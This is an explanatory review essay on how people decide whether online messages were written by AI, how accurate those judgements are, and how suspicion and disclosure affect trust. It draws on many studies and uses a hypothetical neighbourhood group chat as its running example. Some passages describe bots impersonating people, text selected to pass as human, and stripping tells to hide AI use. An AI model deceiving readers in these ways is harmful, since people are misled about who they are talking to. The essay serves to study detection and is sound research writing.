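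However, people also say "too" about things they would dislike anywhere, and some signs seem to work much like items on a checklist. The students hardly disagreed about the em dash. In the Wikipedia study, the researchers created 444 labels for reasons other than references to external resources, and judged that 158 of them (36%) expressed a mismatch with the setting. Two of the most common of these were superficial analysis (16% of reasons) and promotional tone (13%). But the most common label for a feature of the text was vocabulary typical of language models (24%), which the researchers did not count as a mismatch. Editors seem to rely both on a sense of what suits an encyclopedia and on a learned list of suspicious words.

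The contradiction over neutrality may also arise because chatbots write differently in the two settings, balancing both sides when someone asks about ghosting and gushing when someone wants an article about a local museum. Each group would then be describing the AI text it usually sees. The study can't separate this from the effect of the groups' norms, because the students and editors judged different texts. The two general survey questions also didn't specify a setting, so it is partly a guess that students answered them with casual conversation in mind. A better test would show everyone the same paragraph, tell half of them that it came from a group chat and the other half that it came from an encyclopedia, and ask whether a person or an AI wrote it.

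The samples are also narrower than the totals suggest. The 74 surveys may come from as few as 44 people, because many students filled in one before a workshop and another after it. The workshops were part of an AI literacy project and could have influenced the later answers. On Wikipedia, 797 editors placed tags, but three of them placed 70% of the tags, so the percentages above partly reflect those three editors' favourite phrases. Morgenstern and colleagues repeated their analysis of changes over time, such as the shortening of editors' reasons, without those three, but that check doesn't cover the contrast with the students.

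### Writing for a simulated forum

The students and editors were readers, but Lim, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Sword and Shield*, studied people who also had to decide whether to post a chatbot's words themselves. They divided 25 people in Singapore into five groups, and each group played a version of Werewolf, a party game with a hidden villain, on a small online forum.

In each group, one player was the "disinformer", who had to push an assigned opinion and post at least one false statement per round without getting caught. A moderator and three ordinary users tried to identify the disinformer. They discussed subjects such as euthanasia and foreign workers over four rounds, and voted on a suspect at the end of each. The winning side earned about two US dollars per round. Every player had a private chatbot and could paste, edit or ignore its answers.

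Players found the chatbot's answers too long and too formal for a casual forum, and easy to recognise as AI. They tended to pick out the useful parts or discard the answer. One player asked the chatbot for a paragraph in a "human tone". The disinformer in Group 5 often told it to shorten its replies and asked for a draft in "common language". These players evidently expected a style that didn't suit the forum to count against them. Their behaviour is better evidence than a survey answer because they had a little money at stake.

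There is much less evidence that formality itself looks dishonest. It comes from one user in Group 1, who preferred short, natural replies and thought that overly formal ones could look AI-generated and so raise suspicion of disinformation. The rest of the group was slower to make this connection. Its disinformer posted chatbot text throughout the game, and other players noticed, but for three rounds most votes went to a player with an unpopular opinion about conscripting women. The group voted for the disinformer in the fourth round, after the AI-sounding posts had accumulated.

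Group 3's disinformer chatted in the same informal tone as everyone else, typed "LOL", and claimed to have left IT recruitment to become an art therapist and babysitter, while slipping in claims prepared with the chatbot's help. The group named this player as its main suspect in the first round, according to Lim and colleagues' record of the votes, although they write that the player avoided suspicion entirely. Suspicion then moved to others, perhaps partly because of the friendly tone. The later votes are weak evidence of whom the group suspected, because another player persuaded everyone to take turns being the suspect so that each would be sure of winning at least one round's money.

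In Group 5, an informal and emotional style had the opposite effect. One user wrote passionately about poverty. The others asked for more objectivity, and their votes made that user the main suspect in three of the four rounds, once in a tie. The disinformer, who posted dry and slightly false statistics, was never the main suspect. The emotional user had also been making accusations, so tone wasn't the only reason. Still, the two groups seem to have developed different ideas of how a trustworthy person writes, even though they used the same forum under the same rules. That fits the contextual account better than a general rule that formal writing looks suspicious.

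A player in Group 2 pasted in a chatbot's definition of "military life", including its opening offer to help, and labeled it as coming from AI. Other players upvoted it, perhaps because the label changed what they expected. But the upvotes are weak evidence of approval, because the rules required each player to vote on at least two posts per round.

The chatbot was a version of Mixtral, an open model that was weaker than the best commercial models at the time, and a current model might need less editing. Unlike most people reading a forum, the players were also looking for a liar. They were voting on who was spreading disinformation, so a vote against someone doesn't mean the group thought an AI had written that person's posts.

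### When everyone knows it's a chatbot

Experiments with openly identified chatbots avoid part of this problem. If participants already know they are talking to software, a difference in their reactions can't come from discovering it.

Chaves and colleagues took answers that human tourist assistants had given to questions about Flagstaff, Arizona, and rewrote them in the register of DailyDialog, a collection of conversations for people learning English. They kept the information largely the same. Then they told 178 people that a chatbot had produced both versions. For each pair, participants chose the answer that was more appropriate, more credible or a better experience. Overall, they preferred the original answers.

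This could mean that people want a tourist chatbot to write like a tourist assistant, or that they prefer natural text to text that researchers have edited. One original answer ended with "a good midday view of the surrounding area", which became "I believe you might like to enjoy a midday view". In a separate check of naturalness and quality, the rewritten answers received 255 low ratings and the originals 180, out of nearly 1,600 each, although the difference was not statistically significant on any of the four questions.

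The researchers also found that linguistic features helped predict people's choices, while participants' general attitudes towards sociable chatbots did not. But the predictions were only slightly more accurate than always guessing that people would choose the original. Answers with fewer nouns did better, so noun-heavy phrases like "the availability of compatible parts" may count against a reply.

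Chaves and colleagues also suggest that formal connecting words such as "however" may create distance between a chatbot and its user, but the support for this is weaker than it looks. They measured each feature as its count in the original answer minus its count in the rewritten one. By that definition, their negative coefficient for connecting words means that people favoured answers with more of them, yet they conclude the opposite. Either the definition or the interpretation must be wrong. The only other support is a few comments from the 12 people who did the task in a lab, one of whom preferred an answer because it got to the point without a "however".

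Formality is also different from coldness, and some experiments vary one while others vary the other. Derner and colleagues asked people to find an embassy on a map with the help of a chatbot that was either warm and encouraging or brief and businesslike. The warm version left users more satisfied and was associated with more success at the task. But it also repeated instructions when people seemed confused and occasionally mentioned landmarks, so tone wasn't the only difference. People who received written directions and no chatbot did best. Robin's message is both warm and formal, so we can't predict whether users would like it just from knowing that they like warmth.

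Earlier studies of casual chatbots have a similar problem. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) describes a study in which a chatbot that used emoji and abbreviations collected better survey answers than one that followed a standard script. According to the review, these studies compared casual conversation with terse survey language. They didn't include a chatbot that was formal but conversational, which is the style people usually mean when they say something sounds like ChatGPT.

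### When a casual bot seems false

Several experiments suggest that making a bot write like the people in a group chat can backfire, even if a formal reply would be out of place there.

Brandt and Wang had 162 US adults chat for 10 minutes with a companion chatbot. For half of them, the bot kept a fixed style, and for the others it adjusted its style to theirs after every turn. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who used the adaptive bot were less satisfied, though the difference was fairly small (0.35 standard deviations). They also rated their bot as less adaptive than the other group rated the fixed one, although a language analysis found that the adaptive bot had kept closer to its users' style over time.

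Brandt and Wang think the constant adjustments made the bot seem incoherent, so people no longer felt they were talking to one consistent character. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from exploratory analysis after the main result, and it concerns a conversation of many turns. Someone reading a single reply in a comment thread has little chance to notice that the writer's style keeps changing.

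*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested a much more noticeable kind of matching. In the study, 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about small details. An AI assistant suggested answers, in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own variety for the other. Participants could accept a suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

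Both groups relied more on the assistant that used standard English. Speakers of African American English also trusted it more and were more satisfied with it. Speakers of Queer slang had no clear preference overall, but they felt more social presence, a sense of connection, with the assistant that used their slang. People can therefore feel more connected to a bot and still accept its answers less often. Basoah and colleagues had suggested that such mimicry might come across as appropriation, since these ways of speaking are tied to experiences a chatbot hasn't had. Nobody in the experiment thought the assistant was a person, so its language could seem wrong even to people who knew it came from an AI.

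In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), groups of three to five middle school students chatted anonymously with an equal number of bots, each imitating one of the students. After every 100-second round, the students voted on who was a bot. Some voted out classmates for using correct spelling, capital letters and grammar. "The grammar is too perfect," one explained. "Kids don't use grammar when typing."

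The bots had instructions to copy the students' slang, but out-of-date slang sometimes gave them away. Some said "hey fam", which one student hadn't heard anyone use "in like three years". The bots' messages also averaged 34 characters, against the students' 9. Correct grammar made children look like bots too. So these students expected very short messages in the slang their own friends were using that year, which is more specific than "informal" and hard for any outsider to imitate.

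As in the forum game, the players had good reason to be suspicious. The bots also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A newer model might have used better slang, but it would still have needed information about how these particular children talk to each other.

### Is it ridiculous?

There is little evidence that people laugh at replies like Robin's. The clearest example of ridicule comes from a student in Vermont, who compared AI writing to the smile of a depressed fast-food worker whose soul "has been replaced by a rock". But this was one answer to a survey question about AI writing in general, not a response to anybody. Some other students read "this feels very chatgpt" as a put-down, which isn't necessarily a joke.

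A mismatch can also be funny in a friendlier way. Chaves and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which one chatbot used modern English and another used Shakespearean English. People found the modern one easier to use and the Shakespearean one more fun. The Shakespearean chatbot's language was far more out of place than Robin's, but the joke was deliberate, so nobody had to wonder whether a neighbour was being serious.

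None of these experiments measured whether readers made fun of a message or its author, and people may be more polite in a study than in a comment thread. Morgenstern and colleagues plan to examine conversations on Reddit and TikTok in which one person tells another that their writing sounds like AI. Those conversations should show more clearly how often the remark is meant as a joke.

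## How readers decide that a message came from an AI

Dana may notice that Robin's message is out of place and still not know who wrote it. To decide, Dana can consider the message's wording, tone and advice, how quickly it arrived, and what Robin has posted before. Dana can also draw on beliefs about what chatbots can and can't do. Readers use all of these, but some of the cues they mention most often are poor evidence.

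### What readers look at

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people in Finland question two anonymous respondents in writing, one a person and the other ChatGPT 5.2, and say which was the person. Half of these judges began with language, such as slang, typos or grammar. Across all 178 judgements, the most common main basis was signs of a personal life, such as memories, tastes and feelings (41%), followed by language (33%), the supposed limits of chatbots (14%), contact with the physical world (8%) and how well the answers fitted together (5%).

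Readers also judge tone and content. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) showed 252 people in the UK replies to health questions from Reddit, some written by doctors and the others by the old GPT-3.5. Participants took warmth and attention to the patient's particular worries as signs of a human author, and thought generic advice sounded like AI. One wanted the writer to "Lose the vagueness, waffle and arse-covering".

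A very fast reply can be strong evidence that a message came from an AI. At 40 words a minute, Robin would need more than two minutes to type 89 words, so if the message appears after three seconds, Robin almost certainly didn't compose it in answer to Dana. A delay of ten minutes is much less informative, because Robin might have taken a while to paste an AI's answer, and anyone who runs a bot can make it wait. The Finnish test removed this cue by showing both answers at the same time.

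An account's history can reveal a pattern that one message can't. Shulman and colleagues give verified accounts on X as an example of a signal that's hard to fake. Verification might expose a bot posing as a person, but it doesn't help readers judge whether a message from Robin, a real neighbour with a real account, came from an AI.

Some readers rely on what other people have already noticed. When Wikipedia's editors tagged suspected AI text in December 2025, about 80% of the reasons they gave named a feature of the text. Morgenstern and colleagues found that this share had fallen below 20% by September 2026. From July onward, more than half of the reasons each month cited a noticeboard where editors coordinate the removal of AI text, usually with a link and no other explanation. The three most active editors started doing this about two months before others did.

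People's general beliefs about AI affect how they interpret everything else. The middle school students in Schumacher and colleagues' chat game first looked at grammar and later looked for the bots' limits. They noticed that the bots repeated themselves and kept mentioning the hobbies that students had told them about. One student decided that an AI "can't accuse people", though others disagreed about whether accusations were a useful test. Looking for repeated hobbies was sensible because these bots had little other information about the children they were imitating, but it would be less useful against a bot with access to a year of someone's messages.

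### Which cues predict the truth

When readers explain their guesses, they describe the cues they think they relied on. Researchers have to compare each cue with readers' guesses to find out whether it influenced them, and with the actual source to find out whether it is accurate.

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) describes six experiments run shortly before ChatGPT's release. In them, 4,600 people judged whether a person or an AI had written self-descriptions like those on professional, dating and home-rental profiles. In the three main experiments, they were right only 50–52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers or telling them after each guess whether they were right made little difference. But they agreed with each other slightly more often than they would have by chance, so they must have shared some mistaken ideas about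 how AI writing reads.

A separate group of 1,300 people marked which profiles were repetitive, nonsensical or ungrammatical, without trying to identify the author. The researchers measured other features by computer.

| Feature of the profile | Readers tended to guess | It actually pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical errors | AI | Person |
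| Long words | AI | Person |
| Rare word pairs | AI | Person |
| First-person words | Person | Neither |
| Family topics | Person | Neither |

Nonsensical or repetitive text gave readers some useful evidence that a profile was AI-generated. A rule that classified a profile as AI-generated whenever at least one in three raters had marked it as having either problem was right only 58.8% of the time. People asked directly to identify the AI profiles did worse because they mixed these useful cues with misleading ones.

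Jakesch and colleagues then used these habits to fool people. They trained programs to predict which profiles readers would take for human, and used the predictions to select AI-written profiles. New readers classed the selected profiles as human 65.7% of the time, compared with only 51.7% for profiles written by real people.

Judges in Finland did worst when they relied on language. Segersven and Henttonen scored each kind of cue as (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided), where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They counted a judgement as undecided if the judge reported the lowest level of confidence.

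| Basis of the judgement | Score |
|---|---|
| Supposed limits of chatbots | 0.29 |
| Signs of a personal life | 0.14 |
| Contact with the physical world | 0.00 |
| How well the answers fitted together | −0.11 |
| Language | −0.35 |

A score of −0.35 means that wrong answers outnumbered right ones by 35 for every 100 judgements. Judges often assumed that only a person would use everyday Finnish, which differs a lot from formal Finnish. One judge cited a missing comma and a colloquial form translated into English as "gonna". But ChatGPT 5.2 could write this way too. It had written its own instructions for the role, and the researchers added only a target length that matched the human answer.

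The scores for the better strategies are less certain. The advantage for personal questions was just statistically significant, and the one for testing chatbots' limits fell slightly short of significance. The two researchers also initially disagreed about how to classify 39% of the judgements. Both strategies work best in a conversation, where the reader can ask questions. Dana could ask Robin which laptop Robin had repaired, but someone who is only reading a thread has to judge from the existing posts.

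People who read a lot for pleasure have similar trouble. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, gave 15 avid readers two English translations of the openings of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels, each about 8,000 words long. One translation was by a professional and the other by a system built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. After reading both, the readers identified the AI translation in 17 of 30 comparisons, and some of the reasons they gave were more useful than others.

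| Reason for the choice | Among 17 correct choices | Among 13 wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice | 8 | 9 |
| Overly literal phrasing | 6 | 3 |
| Poor sentence flow or grammar | 7 | 4 |
| Voice and emotional tone | 2 | 5 |
| General theories about AI | 5 | 5 |

Two of the theories were that em dashes are a sign of AI and that AI avoids swearing. The counts in the table are too small to establish which reason is best, but they suggest that pointing to a particular awkward sentence is more useful than calling a whole translation "flat".

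Most readers could have explained their choices more simply by saying which translation they preferred. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, they took that one for the human translation. They preferred the professional's version 19 times and the AI's 11 times, and when they preferred the AI's, they always mistook it for the human one. If Dana judges messages the same way, Robin's might seem machine-written partly because it isn't very useful.

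### How often readers are right

In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) tested a setting closer to an ordinary discussion. They showed 1,095 people two short threads, each with an opening post and five replies, and asked them to select the replies written by bots. People were right 42% of the time, and most of their errors were taking bots for humans. Only 54 people correctly judged every reply in one of their two threads, and two did so in both. If everyone had flipped a coin for each reply, about 66 would have got one thread right and one would have got both.

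The 42% partly reflects the mixture of replies. The researchers took the threads from a collection in which bots had written 85% of the posts. If the selected replies had a similar mixture, someone who called every reply human would have scored 15%, and someone who called every reply a bot would have scored 85%. Assuming that writers are human therefore greatly lowers a person's score in this test, though it would be a good policy on a forum with few bots. The human writers had also been playing assigned characters, which may have made their posts sound less natural.

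Radivojevic and colleagues also asked people how comfortable they felt reading the replies. People were less comfortable with replies they had marked as written by bots, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The paper connects this to the uncanny valley, the idea that a robot becomes disturbing when it looks almost human. It concludes that people can feel uncomfortable reading AI text even though they are bad at identifying it.

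The ratings don't support the conclusion that the replies fell into an uncanny valley. People rated the replies they believed came from bots and those they believed came from humans, so the ratings link unease to the perceived source. There was no separate rating for replies they couldn't classify, and the analysis doesn't show that bots' replies bothered people who mistook them for human ones. People might have attributed a reply to a bot because it felt wrong, or it might have felt wrong because they thought a bot wrote it. An uncanny valley would also require almost-human text to make people more uncomfortable than obviously mechanical text, and the survey didn't distinguish between the two.

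Readers may judge better as a group, because they can pool their evidence. On Reddit's r/RealOrAI, members discuss whether pictures and videos are real, and some post examples to which they already know the answer. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, compared the community's overall verdict with the known answer for 285 of these posts. The community's results were much better than most results for individual readers, but they are about images and may not apply to text.

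| Setting | Readers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Online profiles (Jakesch and colleagues) | Participants in three main experiments | 50–52% |
| Social media threads (Radivojevic and colleagues) | 1,095 people, mostly in the US | 42% |
| Advice on back pain (Shulman and colleagues) | 127 people in the UK | About 67% |
| Advice on diabetes (Shulman and colleagues) | 125 people in the UK | About 47% |
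| Translated novels (Ferstler and colleagues) | 15 avid readers, 30 comparisons | 57% |
| Live questioning in Finnish (Segersven and Henttonen) | 36 judges, final verdicts | 47%, with another 8% undecided |
| Pictures and videos (Elmas) | A Reddit community | 72% |

In the health study, accuracy differed widely between back pain and diabetes, even though the task was the same. Half of the participants had the condition or lived with someone who did, but this made no detectable difference to accuracy. A short training session that pointed out repetition and redundant wording in AI-written replies also made no detectable difference. Participants mentioned an emotional or personal touch in the AI's diabetes advice 29 times, but only once for back pain. Because each topic had only three questions, the difference between topics may come from those particular replies rather than from the subject.

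Experience with chatbots may help readers recognise AI text more than experience with the topic does. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer reported in 2025 that people who often write with ChatGPT are good at recognising AI text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) cites their paper as evidence that only such readers appear to do this reliably. This is plausible, since people who ask a chatbot for drafts every day see many examples they know came from an AI, and knowing a lot about back pain provides no such practice. Occasional use may not be enough. Of the 66 people who signed up for the Finnish test, 83% used language models but only 18% did so daily, and the judges as a group did no better than chance.

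### A test with group-chat messages

Laubrock's November 2026 study used messages much like those in Dana's chat. Students in Germany wrote short messages on current topics. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote messages on the same topics, with instructions to sound natural in a private group chat with friends or family. For some messages, the models also received examples of the student's style. The students pointed out what still sounded like AI in those messages, and the models revised them. Laubrock cut every message to its first 25 words and discarded shorter ones, which would have excluded Luis's reply. This left 61 human messages and 239 AI messages.

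In a separate, unpublished experiment, human participants' ratings had an AUC of .82. AUC is the probability that readers rate a randomly chosen AI message closer to the AI end of the scale than a randomly chosen human message. Guessing would give .5 and perfect judgement 1. So people could often recognise messages from recent models, even when those messages were written to fit in.

Language models were much worse at telling AI messages from human ones. Laubrock tested four commercial models with five versions of the question, and none labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. GPT-5.4 identified at most 7% of the messages it had written itself, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Claude answered "human" almost every time, but less confidently for messages an AI had written, so its confidence ratings often put the messages in roughly the right order (AUC between .69 and .90). GPT-5.4-mini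 tended to rate the students' messages as more AI-like than the AI messages (AUC between .20 and .34).

Laubrock also tested six small open-weight models in more detail. On the same scale, four of the finished models scored about .3, and the other two scored .49 and .58. Most of them took long words, many nouns and difficult sentences as signs of AI. Robin's message fits that description, but the pattern was reversed in these chats. On a simple formality score, the AI message was the more formal in only about 40% of human–AI pairs. The figure was 70% for summaries of textbook chapters, where the old stereotype still held.

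Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated idea of AI writing from the many texts describing earlier chatbots. The study can't test this directly, and one of the six models, OLMo 2, didn't follow the pattern. The signs the students had named, such as dashes and perfect capitalisation, hardly distinguished the shortened messages.

Learning from correctly labelled examples in one setting can make detection worse in another. In a further experiment, Laubrock trained a version of OLMo 2 on about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles. It became almost perfect at recognising AI-written news, but its AUC for the chats was about .34, worse than guessing. The features that indicated AI writing in the news articles tended to indicate human writing in the chats. People don't learn the way a small language model does, but someone who has memorised a list of tells from news or Wikipedia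 could make a similar mistake in a group chat.

### What a suspicion is worth

As the example of Reddit replies showed, even a skilled reader's suspicions can be mostly wrong where AI replies are rare. Suppose readers flag 70% of AI replies and 30% of human ones. These numbers are invented, but they describe someone who does better than most of the people in the studies above. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged reply really came from an AI:

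P(AI | flagged) = P(flagged | AI) × P(AI) / [P(flagged | AI) × P(AI) + P(flagged | human) × P(human)]

Suppose a reader correctly flags 70% of AI replies and wrongly flags 30% of human ones. In a thread of 100 replies, ten of them AI, the reader flags seven AI replies and 27 human ones, whose authors may then have to defend their own writing. The probability that a flagged reply is AI is therefore 7 out of 34, or 21%. If 40 of the replies are AI, the reader flags 28 AI replies and 18 human ones, and the probability rises to 61%.

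The reader's overall accuracy is 70% in both threads. Dana therefore can't use a percentage from an experiment to decide how much to trust a suspicion without also having some idea of how common AI replies are in the building's chat.

The invented rates are close to the actual rates on r/RealOrAI, where members flagged 95 of 119 AI posts (80%) and 55 of 166 real posts (33%). About 63% of their flags were correct, but AI had produced 42% of these posts. If AI had produced only 10% of them, the same flagging rates would have made 21% of the flags correct.

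A second opinion adds evidence only if it is at least partly independent of the first. If Luis also flags Robin's message, and the two neighbours make unrelated mistakes, the probability that an AI wrote it rises from 21% to 38% in the first thread. If both neighbours are reacting to "I hope this helps", Luis's agreement adds little.

People can also become more suspicious without getting better at telling AI posts from real ones. Over the year that Elmas studied, the odds that r/RealOrAI would mistake a real post for AI rose by about 16% a month. The community probably caught more of the AI posts as well, and its overall accuracy did not clearly change. People who see more AI content have good reason to be more suspicious, but some of that suspicion falls on people who took their own photographs.

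### Why confidence is a poor guide

Nearly all the students in Vermont thought they could recognise AI writing at least sometimes. People also feel sure about particular texts and are often mistaken. In the translation study, readers were "very" or "extremely" confident in 20 of their 30 final choices, and eight of those 20 were wrong. Readers got seven of the 12 "very" confident choices wrong and one of the eight "extremely" confident ones, but eight choices are too few to show that extreme confidence is reliable.

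One likely reason is that people rarely find out whether they were right. If Dana wrongly decides that Robin used ChatGPT but says nothing, Robin can't correct the mistake. Dana also doesn't notice the AI replies that pass for human ones, so Dana can easily remember a few successes and conclude that AI writing is easy to spot. But feedback isn't a complete solution, because immediate feedback barely helped the readers of online profiles.

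Agreement can make the problem worse. The two assistants in Song and colleagues' counterspeech study agreed on almost everything even when they were close to guessing, so checking with each other would nearly always have reassured them.

A cue can also be easy to notice without being reliable. Readers can see colloquial spelling directly, but they have to interpret a childhood memory to decide whether it sounds genuine. In Finland, judges who had looked for signs of a personal life at least once were less confident in their final verdicts, although this was one of the better approaches. They may have realised how hard the task was. Judges who had tried to check for contact with the physical world were also less confident.

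### Why tells go out of date

A sign of AI writing can stop being reliable when the models change. Nonsense and repetition were the best signs in 2022, but developers had good reason to remove them. Rare word pairs appear to have changed from a sign of human writing to a sign of AI writing. They pointed to human authors in the profiles that Jakesch and colleagues studied. Clark and colleagues later found that recent models used them more often than people did. The two studies used different kinds of text, so changes in the models may not fully explain the difference.

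People who want to hide their use of AI can read the same lists. Once enough readers believe that em dashes come from ChatGPT, Robin can delete them in a few seconds. The people who still use dashes are then mainly those who don't hide their use of AI and those who have always liked dashes. A bot's operator can go further and optimise its messages to exploit readers' beliefs, as the experiment with selected profiles showed. This can work even if the beliefs are false.

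Human writing also changes. If people pick up phrases from chatbots, those phrases become weaker evidence that an AI wrote a message. One group of middle school students took slang as a sign of a human writer, but only if it was current that year.

Morgenstern and colleagues sorted the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for thinking a text was AI-written into 467 labels. Of these, 212 appeared only once, and new ones were still appearing when the study ended in September 2026. Editors who cited the shared list of signs used a narrower range of descriptions than those who didn't. Such a list helps people recognise the kinds of AI text that others have already described, but it may distract them from new signs in the next model's writing.

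## What suspicion does to trust in the writer and the discussion

Dana may think less of Robin after deciding that a chatbot wrote the message, but its length and the missing price could have annoyed Dana anyway. Most research on trust and AI writing has to deal with this problem of separating the effect of suspicion from the effect of the message itself.

### Airbnb profiles and smart replies

In an early study, *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) ran three online experiments in which participants read Airbnb hosts' profiles and rated how trustworthy the hosts seemed. People had written all of the profiles, but the researchers led participants to believe that an AI had written some or all of them.

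Participants who thought every profile came from an AI did not distrust the hosts. Participants were distrustful only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, and they distrusted the hosts whose profiles they believed were AI-written. The researchers named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

A plausible explanation is that people can infer something about a host from AI use only if other hosts don't use it. If the building's chat app drafted everybody's messages, Dana would have no reason to single out Robin. But Luis typed a reply by hand, so Robin's pasted one can look like a lack of effort. Most online discussions mix AI-written and human-written text, and the distrust appeared under that condition.

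Some participants saw a label and others formed their own suspicions. The labels are better evidence of cause and effect, because a clumsy profile could seem both machine-written and untrustworthy without one impression causing the other. The experiments measured trust in individual hosts, so they don't show that people would keep trusting a forum if they thought AI had written everything on it.

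*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) studied smart replies, the short answers that a messaging app suggests and a user can send with one tap. The researchers asked 219 pairs of people to discuss a policy issue and randomly decided who could use smart replies. Nobody could see whether their partner had them.

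Simply comparing people who used many smart replies with people who used few would have been misleading, since friendlier people might use more of them. The researchers therefore relied on the random assignment, a method called instrumental variables. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect of use = (average rating with access − average rating without) / (average use with access − average use without)

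Here, partners rated people with and without access to smart replies, and use is the share of those people's messages that were smart replies. In an invented example, access raises that share from 0 to 20% and the partner's rating by 2 points. The estimated effect of sending only smart replies instead of none is then 2 / 0.2, or 10 points.

Using AI improved the relationship. The estimated increases were 15.66 points in how cooperative the partner seemed and 21.79 in affiliation, or warmth towards the partner. Ten more smart replies per hundred messages would therefore raise these ratings by about 1.6 and 2.2 points.

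Suspected use had the opposite association. After the conversation, participants read a definition of smart replies and estimated how often their partner had used them. The more use they suspected, the less cooperative and more dominant they found the partner, and the less affiliation they felt. This remained true after the researchers accounted for actual use, which correlated only weakly with suspected use (.22).

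This second finding is a correlation, so it can't show that suspicion caused the poor ratings. Someone who had just had an unpleasant conversation might have read the definition and decided it explained their partner's behaviour. A better test would randomly tell some participants that their partner had used smart replies.

In another experiment, with 291 pairs, Hohenstein and colleagues varied the tone of the suggestions. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive ones did, but only because people sent the suggestions. This helps to explain how smart replies can change a relationship without anyone noticing them. But conversations with Google's standard suggestions weren't significantly more positive than those with none, so a cheerful tone may not fully explain the better ratings.

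### Group discussions with AI tools

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, tested a setting closer to Dana's group chat. They put 680 people in the US into groups of five on a forum that resembled Reddit. Each group spent ten minutes on each of three subjects: whether cats are smarter than dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI tool. In the others, everyone had the same one of four tools, all based on GPT-4o:

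- Chat was an assistant in a sidebar that would answer any question.
- Conversation Starter gave ideas for how to begin a reply.
- Feedback commented on a draft before the user posted it.
- Suggestions wrote three replies to choose from, which agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral.

The tools helped the people writing in some ways. Those with Chat or Suggestions became more likely to say that AI would make them join online discussions. Conversation Starter made participation more even within groups, and comments written with its help were more likely to get a reply.

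Dislikes increased under all four tools, although the Suggestions tool also attracted more "love" reactions. People in the Chat and Conversation Starter groups found the comments less informative and lower in quality than people in the groups without AI did.

Participants also rated up to ten replies to their own comments on a scale from 1 to 5 and said whether they thought each of the other members had used AI.

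| Tool | Participants who used it at least once | Participants whom others believed to be using AI | Difference in rating of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.8% | – |
| Chat | 94.4% | 38.9% | −0.18 |
| Conversation Starter | 71.7% | 37.7% | −0.29 |
| Feedback | 74.8% | 39.1% | −0.09 |
| Suggestions | 64.3% | 43.6% | +0.07 |

The differences in the last column come from a regression that adjusts for age, gender, education, work and politics. Only the fall under Conversation Starter is statistically significant in that regression, though the paper's main text also describes significant falls under Chat and Feedback. The safest conclusion is that Conversation Starter lowered the ratings and that Chat and Feedback may have done so too.

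Belief in AI use roughly tripled when the groups had a tool, but it didn't closely match actual use. Chat had the most users, but Suggestions, which had the fewest, aroused the most suspicion. People may have been reacting to visible traces of AI in the comments. Someone can ask a chatbot for a fact about oats and then write a comment unaided, whereas a ready-made reply keeps the AI's wording unless the user changes it. Only 13–16% of the comments in the Chat groups directly shared text with the chatbot's answers.

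Participants could also have guessed that others were using AI because they had an AI tool themselves. Before the first discussion, they read instructions and watched a video about their tool. The researchers didn't tell them whether other people's comments came from AI, but they could easily have imagined that the other four had a tool too. Part of the rise from 13.8% may therefore have had nothing to do with how the comments sounded.

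Suspicion may not have caused the dislikes and lower ratings, because readers could have disliked the comments for being long and generic without suspecting AI. All four tools made comments longer on average, and those in the Chat groups averaged 28.59 words, compared with 18.76 without AI. In their written feedback, 34 participants described the AI's responses as too generic.

The results from the Suggestions groups are evidence against the idea that suspicion alone lowered the ratings. Members of these groups suspected each other most, yet they rated replies about as highly as people without AI did. Suspicion might still have lowered their ratings while the quality of the suggested replies raised them, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

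The published figures also probably overstate how certain the results are. The researchers assigned whole groups to each tool, so each condition contained only 27 or 28 separate groups. The tests appear to treat the roughly 135 people in each condition as independent, although one irritating member could have affected the ratings given by the other four in the group.

To isolate the effect of suspicion, researchers would need to vary access to AI tools separately from readers' beliefs about who is using them. Some groups would have a tool and others wouldn't, and half of the groups of each kind would hear that other members might be using AI. If the groups without a tool disliked comments more when they had heard this, suspicion would have to be the reason. The researchers should ask readers how much they trust each writer as well as how good the comments are, since a reader could find a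 reply useless without thinking the writer dishonest.

### Admitting to AI use

If Robin had written "this is from ChatGPT" above the message, Dana wouldn't need to guess. But disclosing AI use also reduces trust, an effect called the disclosure penalty. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to legitimacy, meaning whether people see a way of behaving as proper.

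Changing the wording of the disclosure or making it mandatory didn't prevent the drop in trust. Schilke and Reimann found that the drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use. Suppose Robin would lose d points of trust by admitting it and e points if exposed, and the chance of exposure is p. By keeping quiet, Robin would lose p × e points on average, which is less than d whenever p is less than d / e. With invented losses of 2 points for admitting it and 3 for exposure, Robin would lose less trust on average by keeping quiet unless the chance of exposure was above two in three. People who care only about their reputation therefore have little reason to disclose AI use that others are unlikely to discover.

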